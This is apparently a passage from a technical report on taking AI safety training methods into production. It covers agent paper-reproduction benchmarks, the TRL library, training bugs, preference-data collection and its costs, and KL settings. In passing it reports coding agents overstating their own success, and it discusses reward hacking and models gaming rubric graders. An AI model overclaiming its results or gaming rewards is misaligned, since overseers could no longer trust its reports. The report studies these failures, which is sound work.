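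*RECLAIM* is a newer and stricter test. For each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, the researchers chose one result in advance and gave the agent a budget of GPU time to reproduce it. A separate language model then graded the run from its logs and outputs instead of trusting the agent's report. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and weights. For papers with no code, where the agent had to reimplement the method as a team would, the best agent reproduced 15%, and the four agents together succeeded in 13 of 132 attempts. A run cost $12.21 on average, far less than an engineer's time, but most runs failed.

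The agents' most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 of 400 runs. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method checked the rebuilt part against a number in the paper before devoting compute to it. The agents' judgments of their own success were unreliable, since they claimed 128 reproductions and the grader confirmed 73. More GPU time wouldn't have prevented the failures, because failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average.

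Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so their results probably understate what the best agents can do. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the strongest models on 93 tasks, mostly from outside machine learning, such as antenna design and computational chemistry. GPT-6 Astra did best and fully reproduced 13 of them (14%). It scored 73% on building the scientific model but 53% on validating the result. The tasks require unfamiliar simulation software, so they are a poor guide to how agents would do on PPO code, but here too the agents did worst at validation.

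Hans and Bilionis (2026) report much better results in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*. They ran an agent 12 times on four papers without the original code, and it matched all 158 of its targets. The agent could mark a result as matched only after recording a run, the origin of the output and a comparison with the paper. But it also chose the targets and decided what counted as a match, and both choices varied between runs of the same paper. Three of the papers date from 2016 and 2017, so the agent may have seen implementations of them in training.

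*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) describes the largest reproduction effort, a 19-day event in 2026. More than 1,200 people used coding agents to try to reproduce 2,226 conference papers. Automated judging verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266, about 12%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

So agents have made a first draft easy to produce, and most of the effort now goes into establishing that the draft is correct. A team that has saved values from the original code can give an agent a much better-defined task than these benchmarks do, because each function has known outputs to match. Saved values should help most in the second and third steps of the procedure. They will help less with scaling up, where there are no reference values and each attempt is expensive. In *RECLAIM*, agents succeeded in only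 one of 48 attempts on the papers with the largest compute budgets. Those budgets were 96 GPU-hours, a small fraction of what it can take to train a safety method into a production model.

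## Using open-source post-training libraries to carry a method into practice

A team doesn't always have to port a method itself, because someone may already have added it to an open-source post-training library. The main example is TRL, which Hugging Face maintains. According to Hugging Face's announcement of version 1.0, *TRL v1.0* (2026), the library has more than 75 methods and 3 million downloads a month.

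### From a paper to a stable trainer

Methods in TRL run through trainers. A trainer is a piece of code that takes a model, a dataset and some settings and runs the training, and closely related methods can share one. The documentation page Hugging Face's *Experimental* sets out how a new trainer gets into the library:

1. A contributor develops it in a separate copy of the code.
2. Once it is ready for early users, it goes into an experimental area inside the package.
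3. The contributor adds tests, a short example and documentation.
4. The maintainers move it to the stable area when its interface has settled and enough people want it.

None of these steps requires anyone to show that the trainer reproduces the paper's results. To decide whether to promote a trainer, the maintainers mainly weigh how many people use the method against how much work it takes to maintain.

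In the stable area, Hugging Face uses the version number to warn users when an upgrade could break their code. Experimental trainers can change or disappear in any release, their bugs may go unfixed, and Hugging Face advises against relying on them in production. It still includes them because researchers publish methods faster than anyone can establish their worth.

Version 1.0 of Hugging Face's TRL library had stable trainers for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, DPO and two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO. Both reinforcement learning methods score several answers to the same prompt against one another, which avoids training the extra model that PPO uses to estimate expected reward. Hugging Face named KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs, as a candidate for promotion to stable. The *TRL* documentation now lists KTO as stable, along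 with a trainer for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model. PPO is still experimental.

People also use TRL's trainers through other tools. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, build directly on TRL, and LLaMA-Factory uses TRL for PPO, KTO and ORPO training. Hugging Face says these dependencies forced it to treat TRL as a stable library, because renaming an argument or changing a default could immediately break someone else's product.

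TRL's code is unusually repetitive. Its maintainers prefer copying code between trainers to sharing base classes, so large parts of RLOO and GRPO are identical almost line for line. They do this because they had seen earlier abstractions fail. For example, a reward model looked essential under PPO, became optional with DPO, and was often just a simple checking program under GRPO. A team adapting a method can more easily read one trainer and change it without affecting the others, but anyone who fixes a bug in one copy has to remember to fix it in the rest.

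### Choosing a library

TRL's competitors include libraries for reinforcement learning on large clusters. The table below condenses part of Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison. Some of the ratings are judgments about rival products, so they are best treated as a starting point.

| Library | Scale | Generating rollouts | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning | Setup burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
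| TRL | Several machines, no built-in tensor parallelism | vLLM, optional | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | Low |
| OpenRLHF | Clusters, using Ray and DeepSpeed | vLLM | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | High |
| verl | Tested on a model with 671 billion parameters | Separate engine | None | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO and others | Very high |
| PRIME-RL | Clusters, with tensor and expert parallelism | Separate vLLM server | None | Asynchronous GRPO-style training | High |

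Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across GPUs, and Ray is software that coordinates work across machines. The comparison leaves out NVIDIA's NeMo RL, another library for large runs.

Download counts are a poor way to choose between these libraries. TRL had 3 million downloads a month, compared with 101,600 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF, but these figures include automated installs, and installing a tool built on TRL usually downloads TRL too. PyTorch's torchtune had gone 11 months without a release but still had more than three times as many downloads as verl. verl had more GitHub stars than TRL (20,200 versus 17,800).

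For reinforcement learning, how a library generates rollouts matters more. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 libraries, notes that generating one batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the training GPUs sit idle. The common solution is to run generation and training on separate groups of GPUs and transfer new weights without making either group wait. At version 1.0, TRL still mostly alternated between generation and training. SemiAnalysis also concluded from training experiments with open-source frameworks that efficiency depends on matching the trainer to the generator.

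A reasonable rule is to take the first of these that applies:

1. If the company already has a training system for models of the size it ships, port the method into that system and use a library's trainer as the reference to compare against.
2. If the method needs only supervised examples or preference pairs, use TRL. If the model is too large for it, try OpenRLHF for DPO.
3. If the method needs reinforcement learning and the model trains comfortably in TRL, use TRL, at least for the first experiments.
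4. If the model is too large, or the GPUs spend most of their time waiting for rollouts, use verl or PRIME-RL.

A team should apply the rule to the model it will release rather than to its pilot model, because moving from TRL to verl later means porting the method a second time. It should also pin the exact version of the library it picks, especially if it uses an experimental trainer.

### How DPO reached released models

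DPO had an unusually quick passage. The paper appeared in May 2023, and Hugging Face published a guide to fine-tuning Llama 2 with it on August 8 of that year. The method was easy to add because it needs only preference pairs, the model and a frozen copy of the model from before training. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

−log σ(β · [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂))])

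where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the frozen copy, σ the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β a setting that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the copy, and the rejected one less likely.

Hugging Face's *TRL* package page describes DPO as a method used to post-train Llama 3 "and many other models." The Olmo 3 report is better evidence that DPO is used in practice, since it comes from the model's own developers and documents a DPO stage. Neither source shows that the developers ran TRL's code. The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code, so a large developer could easily write its own version.

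Developers also changed the method. Tülu 3, another family of open models, was trained with a version that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, to keep answer length from distorting the comparison. TRL now offers this loss too. But for answers of about 200 tokens, the division makes the term in brackets roughly 200 times smaller, so a β that suited the original loss will be far too small. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which gives TRL settings for published methods, lists the loss for Tülu 3 but not a β.

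### Safety-specific methods

DPO is a general method that a team can apply to safety data. Methods that researchers designed specifically for safety have mostly not made it into TRL. The *Paper Index* has no entry for these four:

- Circuit breakers, which train a model so that the activations leading to harmful output get disrupted.
- Machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge.
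- Safe RLHF, which trains a separate model of harmfulness and limits harm while maximizing helpfulness.
- Constitutional AI.

The closest entries concern reward models. One cites a paper whose title is about using ensembles of reward models against reward hacking (high scores for answers that aren't good), but describes a TRL setting for a smaller idea from the same paper. A reward model learns only from differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the ordinary loss unchanged. The setting keeps the average score near zero by adding a penalty, η(r₁ + r₂)², on the scores of the two answers in each pair. This is useful, but someone who searched the index for a defense against reward hacking could easily mistake it for the ensembles.

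Much of this pattern is probably due to how well a method fits the existing trainers. The index's entries for the DPO trainer use 15 different loss settings, because a new loss on preference pairs needs little new code. By contrast, circuit breakers need a loss on the model's internal activations, and Safe RLHF needs a second scoring model and a constraint. Constitutional AI's absence from the index matters less, because most of its special work is in generating data from written principles, and a team can then train on that data with ordinary trainers. A safety researcher who wants a method to spread therefore has a practical reason to express it as a loss on preference pairs or as a reward function, which TRL's GRPO trainer accepts as an argument.

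### What a library leaves to the team

A library's trainer doesn't include the preference data or safety examples that a method needs, and it often lacks usable settings. The GRPO paper doesn't give its hyperparameters, so TRL's *Paper Index* substitutes those of DeepSeek-R1, a later model. The XPO paper doesn't give values either, so the index uses TRL's defaults.

Copying a paper's settings exactly can also go wrong. The index gives a learning rate of 0.000001 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO, a closely related method, each taken from the method's original paper. The higher rate would very likely ruin a large language model. Batch size is easier to get wrong. The DPO entry uses the paper's batch size of 64 for a setting that applies to each GPU, so on eight GPUs the total batch size is 512.

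Even a promoted method can be sensitive to batch size and learning rate. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page recommends at least four examples per step on each device, because KTO estimates how far the model has drifted by comparing examples within that small batch. A large total batch doesn't help if the batch on each device is too small. At the default β of 0.1, the page advises a learning rate of no more than 0.000001 for most models, and a lower one if β is smaller.

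A team also has to evaluate the result itself. The reward margin comes from the same probabilities that training adjusts, so it can rise without users getting better answers, even though the KTO page says a rising margin indicates that the model is generating them. In its version 1.0 announcement, Hugging Face similarly complains that training is "still too often driven by vibes."

The library's version may not match the paper's either. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, has five main components, and TRL supports four. The index only partly reproduces a recipe called ScaleRL. By default, TRL's GRPO trainer also applies a correction to the KL penalty from a later DeepSeek report, so someone who copies the index's GRPO settings gets a different penalty from the original, though probably a better one. In the release notes for *v0.9.3 RLOO / PPOv2 Trainer, RM Visualization*, Hugging Face introduced a second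 PPO trainer that it called "more aligned with OpenAI's PPO implementation," which implies that the first trainer was further from the original.

Finally, a library doesn't explain how to combine its methods. Verma complains that each paper contributes one piece and none gives the order in which to use the pieces, and a library of more than 75 methods doesn't provide that order either.

### Bugs that changed published results

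The best-documented case of library bugs affecting research is in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026). Two bugs had weakened the baselines in some of the papers claiming that mixing supervised examples into reinforcement learning works better than supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

The larger bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that spreads training across GPUs. To save GPU memory, users can combine gradient accumulation, which processes each batch in pieces, with an optimizer that runs in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, DeepSpeed passed only the gradients from the first piece of each batch to the optimizer in this setup. With 16 pieces per batch, fifteen sixteenths of the data had no effect. The bug caused no crashes, and it affected every library that used DeepSpeed this way, including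 TRL, OpenRLHF and LLaMA-Factory.

The other bug was in how OpenRLHF averaged the loss. Suppose one piece of a batch has 100 answer tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average of 1. The correct average over all tokens is 1.1. OpenRLHF averaged the two averages to get 1.5, which gave each token in the short piece nine times the weight of a token in the long one. LLaMA-Factory had the same bug, and so did verl until November 2025. According to a note in TRL's index, one of TRL's GRPO losses averages over the tokens in a batch but not over accumulated batches, which can produce a similar distortion.

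Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with each bug fixed in turn, using three seeds each time:

| Code | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl (separate implementation) | 53.8 |

The bugs skewed the comparison because researchers had built the new methods in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, but trained the supervised baselines elsewhere. With correct code, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning averaged 57.0 on mathematics, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed method. The mixed method still did better on tests outside mathematics, 62.5 against 59.9. Its baseline had also been weak for a reason other than the bugs, mainly a learning rate ten times lower than the other papers used.

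Earlier researchers had used a simpler prompt for Llama 3.1 8B because they found that it couldn't follow the full one. After correct fine-tuning, the model followed the full prompt without trouble, so the earlier failure was probably due to the training bug rather than a limit of the model.

These experiments trained models on mathematics, but the bugs don't depend on the subject. Someone fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests with the faulty DeepSpeed setup would have lost most of the data in the same way, and might have concluded that the method was weak. The most useful check is to run the same small job in two libraries with separate code and compare the loss and the size of the gradients. Here the faulty setup's gradients were much smaller than verl's, which exposed the optimizer bug without running a benchmark.

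Teams should also check a library's defaults. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL's KTO trainer pads with the end-of-sequence token, a shortcut that can stop a model from learning to end its answers. It does no harm if the code identifies padding by its position, but a team should confirm that the token ending each answer still counts in the loss.

### Whether libraries decide which methods spread

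Some people in the field argue that libraries determine which methods get adopted, and this is partly true for small teams. If TRL has a trainer for a method, a small team can try it in an afternoon, and tools that depend on TRL can make the method available to people who have never read the paper. TRL supports more than 75 methods, and a method it doesn't support has to compete with them for adoption.

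But library support clearly isn't enough to bring a method into practice. ORPO and CPO have both had trainers in TRL since before version 1.0, and a GitHub user contributed the CPO trainer, according to Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*. Both trainers are still experimental, while KTO's has moved to the stable list. Hugging Face promotes methods partly because people already use them, so the stable list largely reflects existing demand. A released model's recipe also used the length-normalized DPO loss before TRL's index credited that recipe, and large developers with their own training systems don't need to wait for a library to add a method.

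Nobody seems to have separated the two effects, which would be hard because the same qualities that attract users to a simple method like DPO also make it easy to add to a library. Most plausibly, libraries strongly influence what small teams try and have much less influence on what large developers ship. This makes it hard to tell why some safety methods are missing from the libraries. TRL may lack circuit breakers because few users want them, but demand may be low because trying them takes so much work.

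## Collecting human preference data at production scale

To use DPO or train a reward model, the team has to find or collect comparisons of model answers. Open datasets provide some of these comparisons, but the answers come from other developers' models, and the datasets may contain no harmful requests.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Meta gathered 1,418,091 comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 comparisons (*Llama 2*, 2023). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, labeled by more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

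### From guidelines to finished labels

The team first has to write down what makes one answer better than another. NVIDIA's guidelines put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and use length only to break ties. They also work through hard cases. If a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, an answer that names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that gets the date and city right but names the wrong winner.

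Guidelines change once raters start using them. OpenAI at first asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful," but raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use it. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. It also told raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Storing the guideline version with every label lets the team see which labels to redo after a change.

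Developers then recruit and test raters. OpenAI asked candidates to flag sensitive text, rank answers, and write replies to sensitive prompts. For flagging and ranking, it set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers. Meta's four tests included one with 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking, and writing, and another with 31 questions on grading answers. To pass the grading test, candidates had to match Meta's staff on more than 26 questions. Tests like these select people who share the developer's judgment, but those people don't necessarily agree with one another. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group that wasn't screened agreed 77.3% of the time.

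The team then samples answers from the current model, which need to differ enough for the choice between them to be informative. Meta's raters wrote a prompt and saw two answers from different variants of the model, sampled with varying amounts of randomness. When raters called one answer "significantly better," Meta's safety reward model picked the same one 94.3% of the time. When they called the difference negligible or were unsure, it matched their choice 55.3% of the time, barely above chance.

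Raters' comparisons of answers are more stable than their scores. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that they drifted as raters got used to the changing model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI later had raters rank four to nine answers at once. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so 33,000 prompts could produce between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI treated them as separate examples. Totals from different projects are therefore hard to compare.

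### Agreement, adjudication and audits

Agreement of 73% sounds poor, but two raters disagree whenever either one makes a mistake that the other doesn't. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, the researchers themselves agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so hiring better raters may not help much. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made mistakes independently, 73% agreement would mean that each rater is right about 84% of the time and a majority of three about 93% of the time. Both assumptions are generous, because some comparisons are a matter of taste and raters often share the same misconceptions.

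Cohen's kappa, another common measure, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two equally likely choices, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. Wang and colleagues report 0.89, using a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Much of the difference may come from filtering. NVIDIA collected three to five labels for each comparison, on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and kept the three that agreed most. If five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the dataset keeps 2, 2 and 1, which look nearly unanimous even though two of the five raters preferred the first answer. A team should also compute agreement before filtering.

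NVIDIA discarded a comparison if even the closest three labels were more than two points apart. This is sensible for a general dataset, but in safety work the policy is often unclear in the contested cases, and discarding them leaves the model without examples of them. A senior reviewer can decide these cases instead and add each decision to the guidelines.

Audits are meant to catch careless raters and fraud. For OpenAI's 2019 project, the vendor Scale AI added comparisons with known answers to the real work and tracked each rater's accuracy on them. Raters couldn't tell the test items apart at first, but they could once training had changed the model's style. Test items therefore need replacing whenever the model changes. Checking how much each person contributes also helps. In *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, five of 56 contractors provided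 about half the data, so one bad rater among those five could have affected around a tenth of it.

Raters can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. The developer then pays human rates for a label from an unknown AI model. NVIDIA banned raters from using language models, and its two vendors took steps to prevent it, but such a ban is hard to enforce when people work remotely. To detect chatbot use, a team can look for implausibly fast work and near-identical written justifications, or include comparisons that popular chatbots are known to get wrong.

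Outsiders rarely learn how thorough these checks were. *Llama 2* describes a manual review of annotations, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, finds it unclear whether the review covered preference comparisons or only supervised fine-tuning examples.

### Why old comparisons lose value

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones it trained on. If an early model often ignores half the question, raters' choices will mostly teach the reward model that complete answers are better. After a round of training, nearly every answer is complete, so completeness no longer separates good answers from bad ones. The differences that matter now, such as a subtle factual error or an unnecessary refusal, hardly appear in the old data. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because it pushes the model toward whatever scores highest, including unusual answers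 that no rater saw.

Meta collected comparisons from the latest Llama 2 chat model before each new round of tuning. For the image data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta made weekly updates to the pool of models that produced answers. New comparisons also get harder to make. As Llama 2 improved, the share of pairs that raters found nearly equal rose sharply. Meta was also asking for harder prompts and longer conversations, so later comparisons took more reading.

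Old preference data keeps some of its value. Meta kept open datasets comparing other models' answers in its training mix because it saw no harm from them. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, with a smaller number from models trained with PPO. In 2025, NVIDIA's reward models led two benchmarks after training on answers from 17 models that had been popular in August 2024. A team can label a small set of answers from each new model and test the old reward model on it, rather than buying new data on a fixed schedule. A clear drop in accuracy would justify buying a new batch.

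### Published prices

The price of a judgment depends mainly on who makes it and how long the answers take to read. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people to label short TikTok comments for hate speech, a simpler task than comparing answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a set of open reward models, reports the cost of comparisons by fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of its authors. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates what a buyer would pay today for general preference data, counting only the raters' labor. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), raters who explained their choices earned about €15 an hour and compared about six pairs an hour. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 judgments of legal work from 51 lawyers and valued the judgments at $48,500, based on rates of $125 an hour for some lawyers and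 $1,000 an hour for others.

| Task | Source | Price per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a short comment | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.08 |
| General comparison | *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–0.70 |
| General comparison | *Human or Synthetic?* | $1.30–1.55 |
| Code comparison with a written reason | *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* | about €2.50 |
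| Lawyer's comparison or rubric score | *JudgmentBench* | about $16 |

These figures are researchers' costs and estimates, and a large developer buying through a vendor may pay quite different rates. At $1.30 to $1.55 each, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $1.8 million to $2.2 million in labor. That estimate is probably too low, because Meta's raters also wrote the prompts and held conversations averaging almost four turns.

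Demand for expensive raters has grown quickly. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (The Information) that the recruiting company Handshake was earning nearly $1 billion a year in gross revenue from AI training, up from $550 million. Companies like Handshake supply lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade models' answers. Gross revenue normally includes contractors' pay, so it is closer to developers' spending than to Handshake's profit.

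### A worked budget

Suppose a team wants 40,000 general comparisons, about the size of NVIDIA's dataset, at $1.50 per label. It also wants 5,000 comparisons on specialist topics at the lawyers' rate of $16. It makes four more assumptions:

- Three raters label each comparison.
- Rejected work and audit items add 20%.
- Management, training and tools add 25%.
- The team refreshes the data three times in the following year, each time with a batch half the original size.

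| Running total | General | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| One label per comparison | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Three labels per comparison | $180,000 | $240,000 |
| With rejected work and audits | $216,000 | $288,000 |
| With management | $270,000 | $360,000 |
| With three refresh rounds | $675,000 | $900,000 |

The total of $1,575,000 is more than 11 times the cost of labeling everything once. Repeat labels multiply the cost by 3, refreshing multiplies it by 2.5, and rejected work and management together add another 50%. The price of a label matters more than any of these, because experts account for 57% of the budget but only 11% of the comparisons. By contrast, the 12,000 GPU-hours in the earlier compute example cost at most $36,000.

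The easiest way to save money is to collect fewer repeat labels. If three raters label only a random tenth of the comparisons and one rater labels the rest, the team can still measure agreement, and the total falls to $630,000. Individual labels will be noisier, but the team can spend part of the saving on more prompts, which may well improve training more than the repeat labels would. Repeat labels are more useful in test sets, because an error there distorts every decision the team bases on them.

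The rejected share could be much higher for a small project. OpenAI found in 2019 that the labels it paid for while looking for good raters could easily outnumber those a short training run needed.

The team should also check its price per label against the time each comparison takes. WebGPT's comparisons took about ten minutes each because raters had to follow an answer's references. At that speed, $1.50 a label comes to $9 an hour, and the first 120,000 general labels would take 20,000 hours. The schedule can be as limiting as the budget. Skywork's small team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week, and at that rate the 120,000 labels would take 40 to 60 weeks.

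### Cheaper substitutes

The most developed substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model chooses the better answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested it at Google by training one reward model on human choices and another on choices by PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller model with reinforcement learning. The AI labeler judged every pair of answers twice, once in each order, because it tended to favor an answer based on its position. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the results below show how often people preferred the trained model's answers to those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. For harmless dialogue, they show how often people rated the answers harmless.

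| Task | Result, human feedback | Result, AI feedback | Reward model accuracy, human | Reward model accuracy, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The differences in the first two rows' results aren't statistically significant, so AI feedback did about as well there even though its reward models predicted human choices less accurately. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because people judged only whether each answer was harmful, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. A team that wants to replace human safety labels on this evidence also needs to measure unnecessary refusals.

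Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. They used list prices at the time and left out the costs of training raters, hiring experts and setting up the AI labeler. The gap has since widened. *Human or Synthetic?* puts a synthetic comparison at $0.010 to $0.019, including generating the conversation, which is roughly 70 to 150 times less than its estimate for a human comparison. At those prices, the 40,000 general comparisons in the budget would cost less than $800.

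Preference labels from an AI carry that AI's biases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats the AI's probability of preferring an answer as a stand-in for the human probability, and errors in that stand-in can carry over into the trained model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes human data as high in noise and low in bias. Noise tends to cancel out as a team buys more labels, but bias doesn't. If the AI labeler rates long answers too highly, the reward model will learn to do the same, even from a million labels. The textbook recommends starting with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human data later.

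NVIDIA's researchers argue that human specialists are still worth paying for, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring them despite having the strongest models. They add that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data labeled by GPT-4. Combining human and AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries, it did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

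A written constitution, as in Constitutional AI, gives the AI labeler explicit principles to judge by. After a policy change, the team can edit the text and have the AI relabel everything, whereas human raters would need retraining and weeks of work. But the labels then depend on how the AI interprets the wording, and people who read real answers may notice problems that no principle covers.

With rubric graders, experts write a checklist for each task and a model scores answers against it, so the team pays experts once per task rather than once per comparison. But the checklist omits whatever its writers didn't think of, and the model being trained can learn to satisfy the items without giving better answers.

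A simpler kind of direct grading skips the reward model. Lee and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, so there was no reward model to become outdated. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. This method requires a call to the grader on every rollout.

A small set of expert labels can also guide a much larger automatic process. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human verification, software curated tens of millions more, and the human effort reportedly drove most of the gains. People probably labeled far fewer pairs directly, since 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for nine months comes to about 80,000 to 120,000. This approach loses coverage because the automatic stage can extend the experts' judgment only to cases like those they saw.

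### What safety data adds

Safety raters have to read harmful material. More than half of Meta's safety comparisons contained at least one unsafe answer. In 18% only the preferred answer was safe, and in another 35% both were unsafe. The budget therefore has to cover shorter shifts, breaks, psychological support and letting raters skip a topic without losing pay. NVIDIA avoided this problem by removing unsafe prompts before labeling and telling raters to flag and skip any that remained, even when the user asked for a bomb recipe for a novel, so its dataset is of little use for teaching a model when to refuse.

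Comparisons alone aren't enough for safety, because when both answers are unsafe, the rater's choice shows only which is less bad. Meta collected a separate safety label for each pair and added a term based on that label to the reward model's loss. The share of unsafe answers that the reward model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

Some topics limit who can label the data. For example, a developer can't responsibly put detailed answers about making pathogens more dangerous on an open labeling platform, so it needs vetted specialists working on secure machines. An AI labeler spares people from reading the material, but it may misjudge which technical steps are dangerous, and a jailbreak that works on the model being trained may also work on the labeler.

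Specialists are scarce as well as expensive. *JudgmentBench*'s lawyers averaged 60 judgments each. If a developer finds five suitable biologists who average the same number, it gets 300 judgments, enough to label 100 comparisons three times each. It could use these for a rough check on an AI labeler, but they are far too few to train a reward model.

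## Keeping training stable and finding workable hyperparameters

When training starts, the paper's settings may fail even if the port is exact. The best settings and the best method can both change with model size. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained several sizes of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies. SimPO is a variant of DPO that works without the frozen copy of the model and divides each answer's log probability by the answer's length.

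| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |

A team that ran its pilot at 1.5 billion parameters would have rejected SimPO, which did best at 7 billion. Formatting explains part of the reversal. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B model lost 3.9 points because it gave correct answers in the wrong format. Li also trained the 7B model with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters.

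A production pipeline also differs from a pilot in more than parameter count. Answers are longer, runs last longer, and rollouts are often generated on a separate group of GPUs. The model may be a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. The developer also has to train for mathematics, coding and other tasks in the same run as the safety objective.

### The KL coefficient and the DPO loss

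Reinforcement learning with a reward model usually tries to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer that the model π generates, r(x, y) the reward, and E the average over prompts and answers. π₀ is the reference model, normally the checkpoint from which the stage started. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the answers π generates, and it is zero when the two models agree. β is the KL coefficient. For each prompt, the model that maximizes this objective is

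π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a reference model gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time (reward 1) and a better answer 9.99% of the time (reward 2). The remaining 0.01% of the time it gives a bad answer that the reward model overrates (reward 3). The formula then gives these probabilities:

| β | Ordinary answer | Better answer | Overrated answer |
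|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 23.8% | 74.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 95.7% |

If β is too high, the team pays for a run that barely changes the model, and if it is too low, an answer that the reference model almost never gave comes to dominate the model's output. Real runs stop well before reaching this optimum, so a low β does less damage in a short run than in a long one. The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so a published β is of little use to a team whose rewards are on a different scale.

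Some developers set β to zero, which removes the penalty. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) does this, as do several reports on large training runs. The reward in that paper is whether a math answer is correct, which is hard to fake. A learned reward for harmlessness is easier to exploit, so removing the penalty is riskier for a safety method.

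DPO comes from the same objective. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

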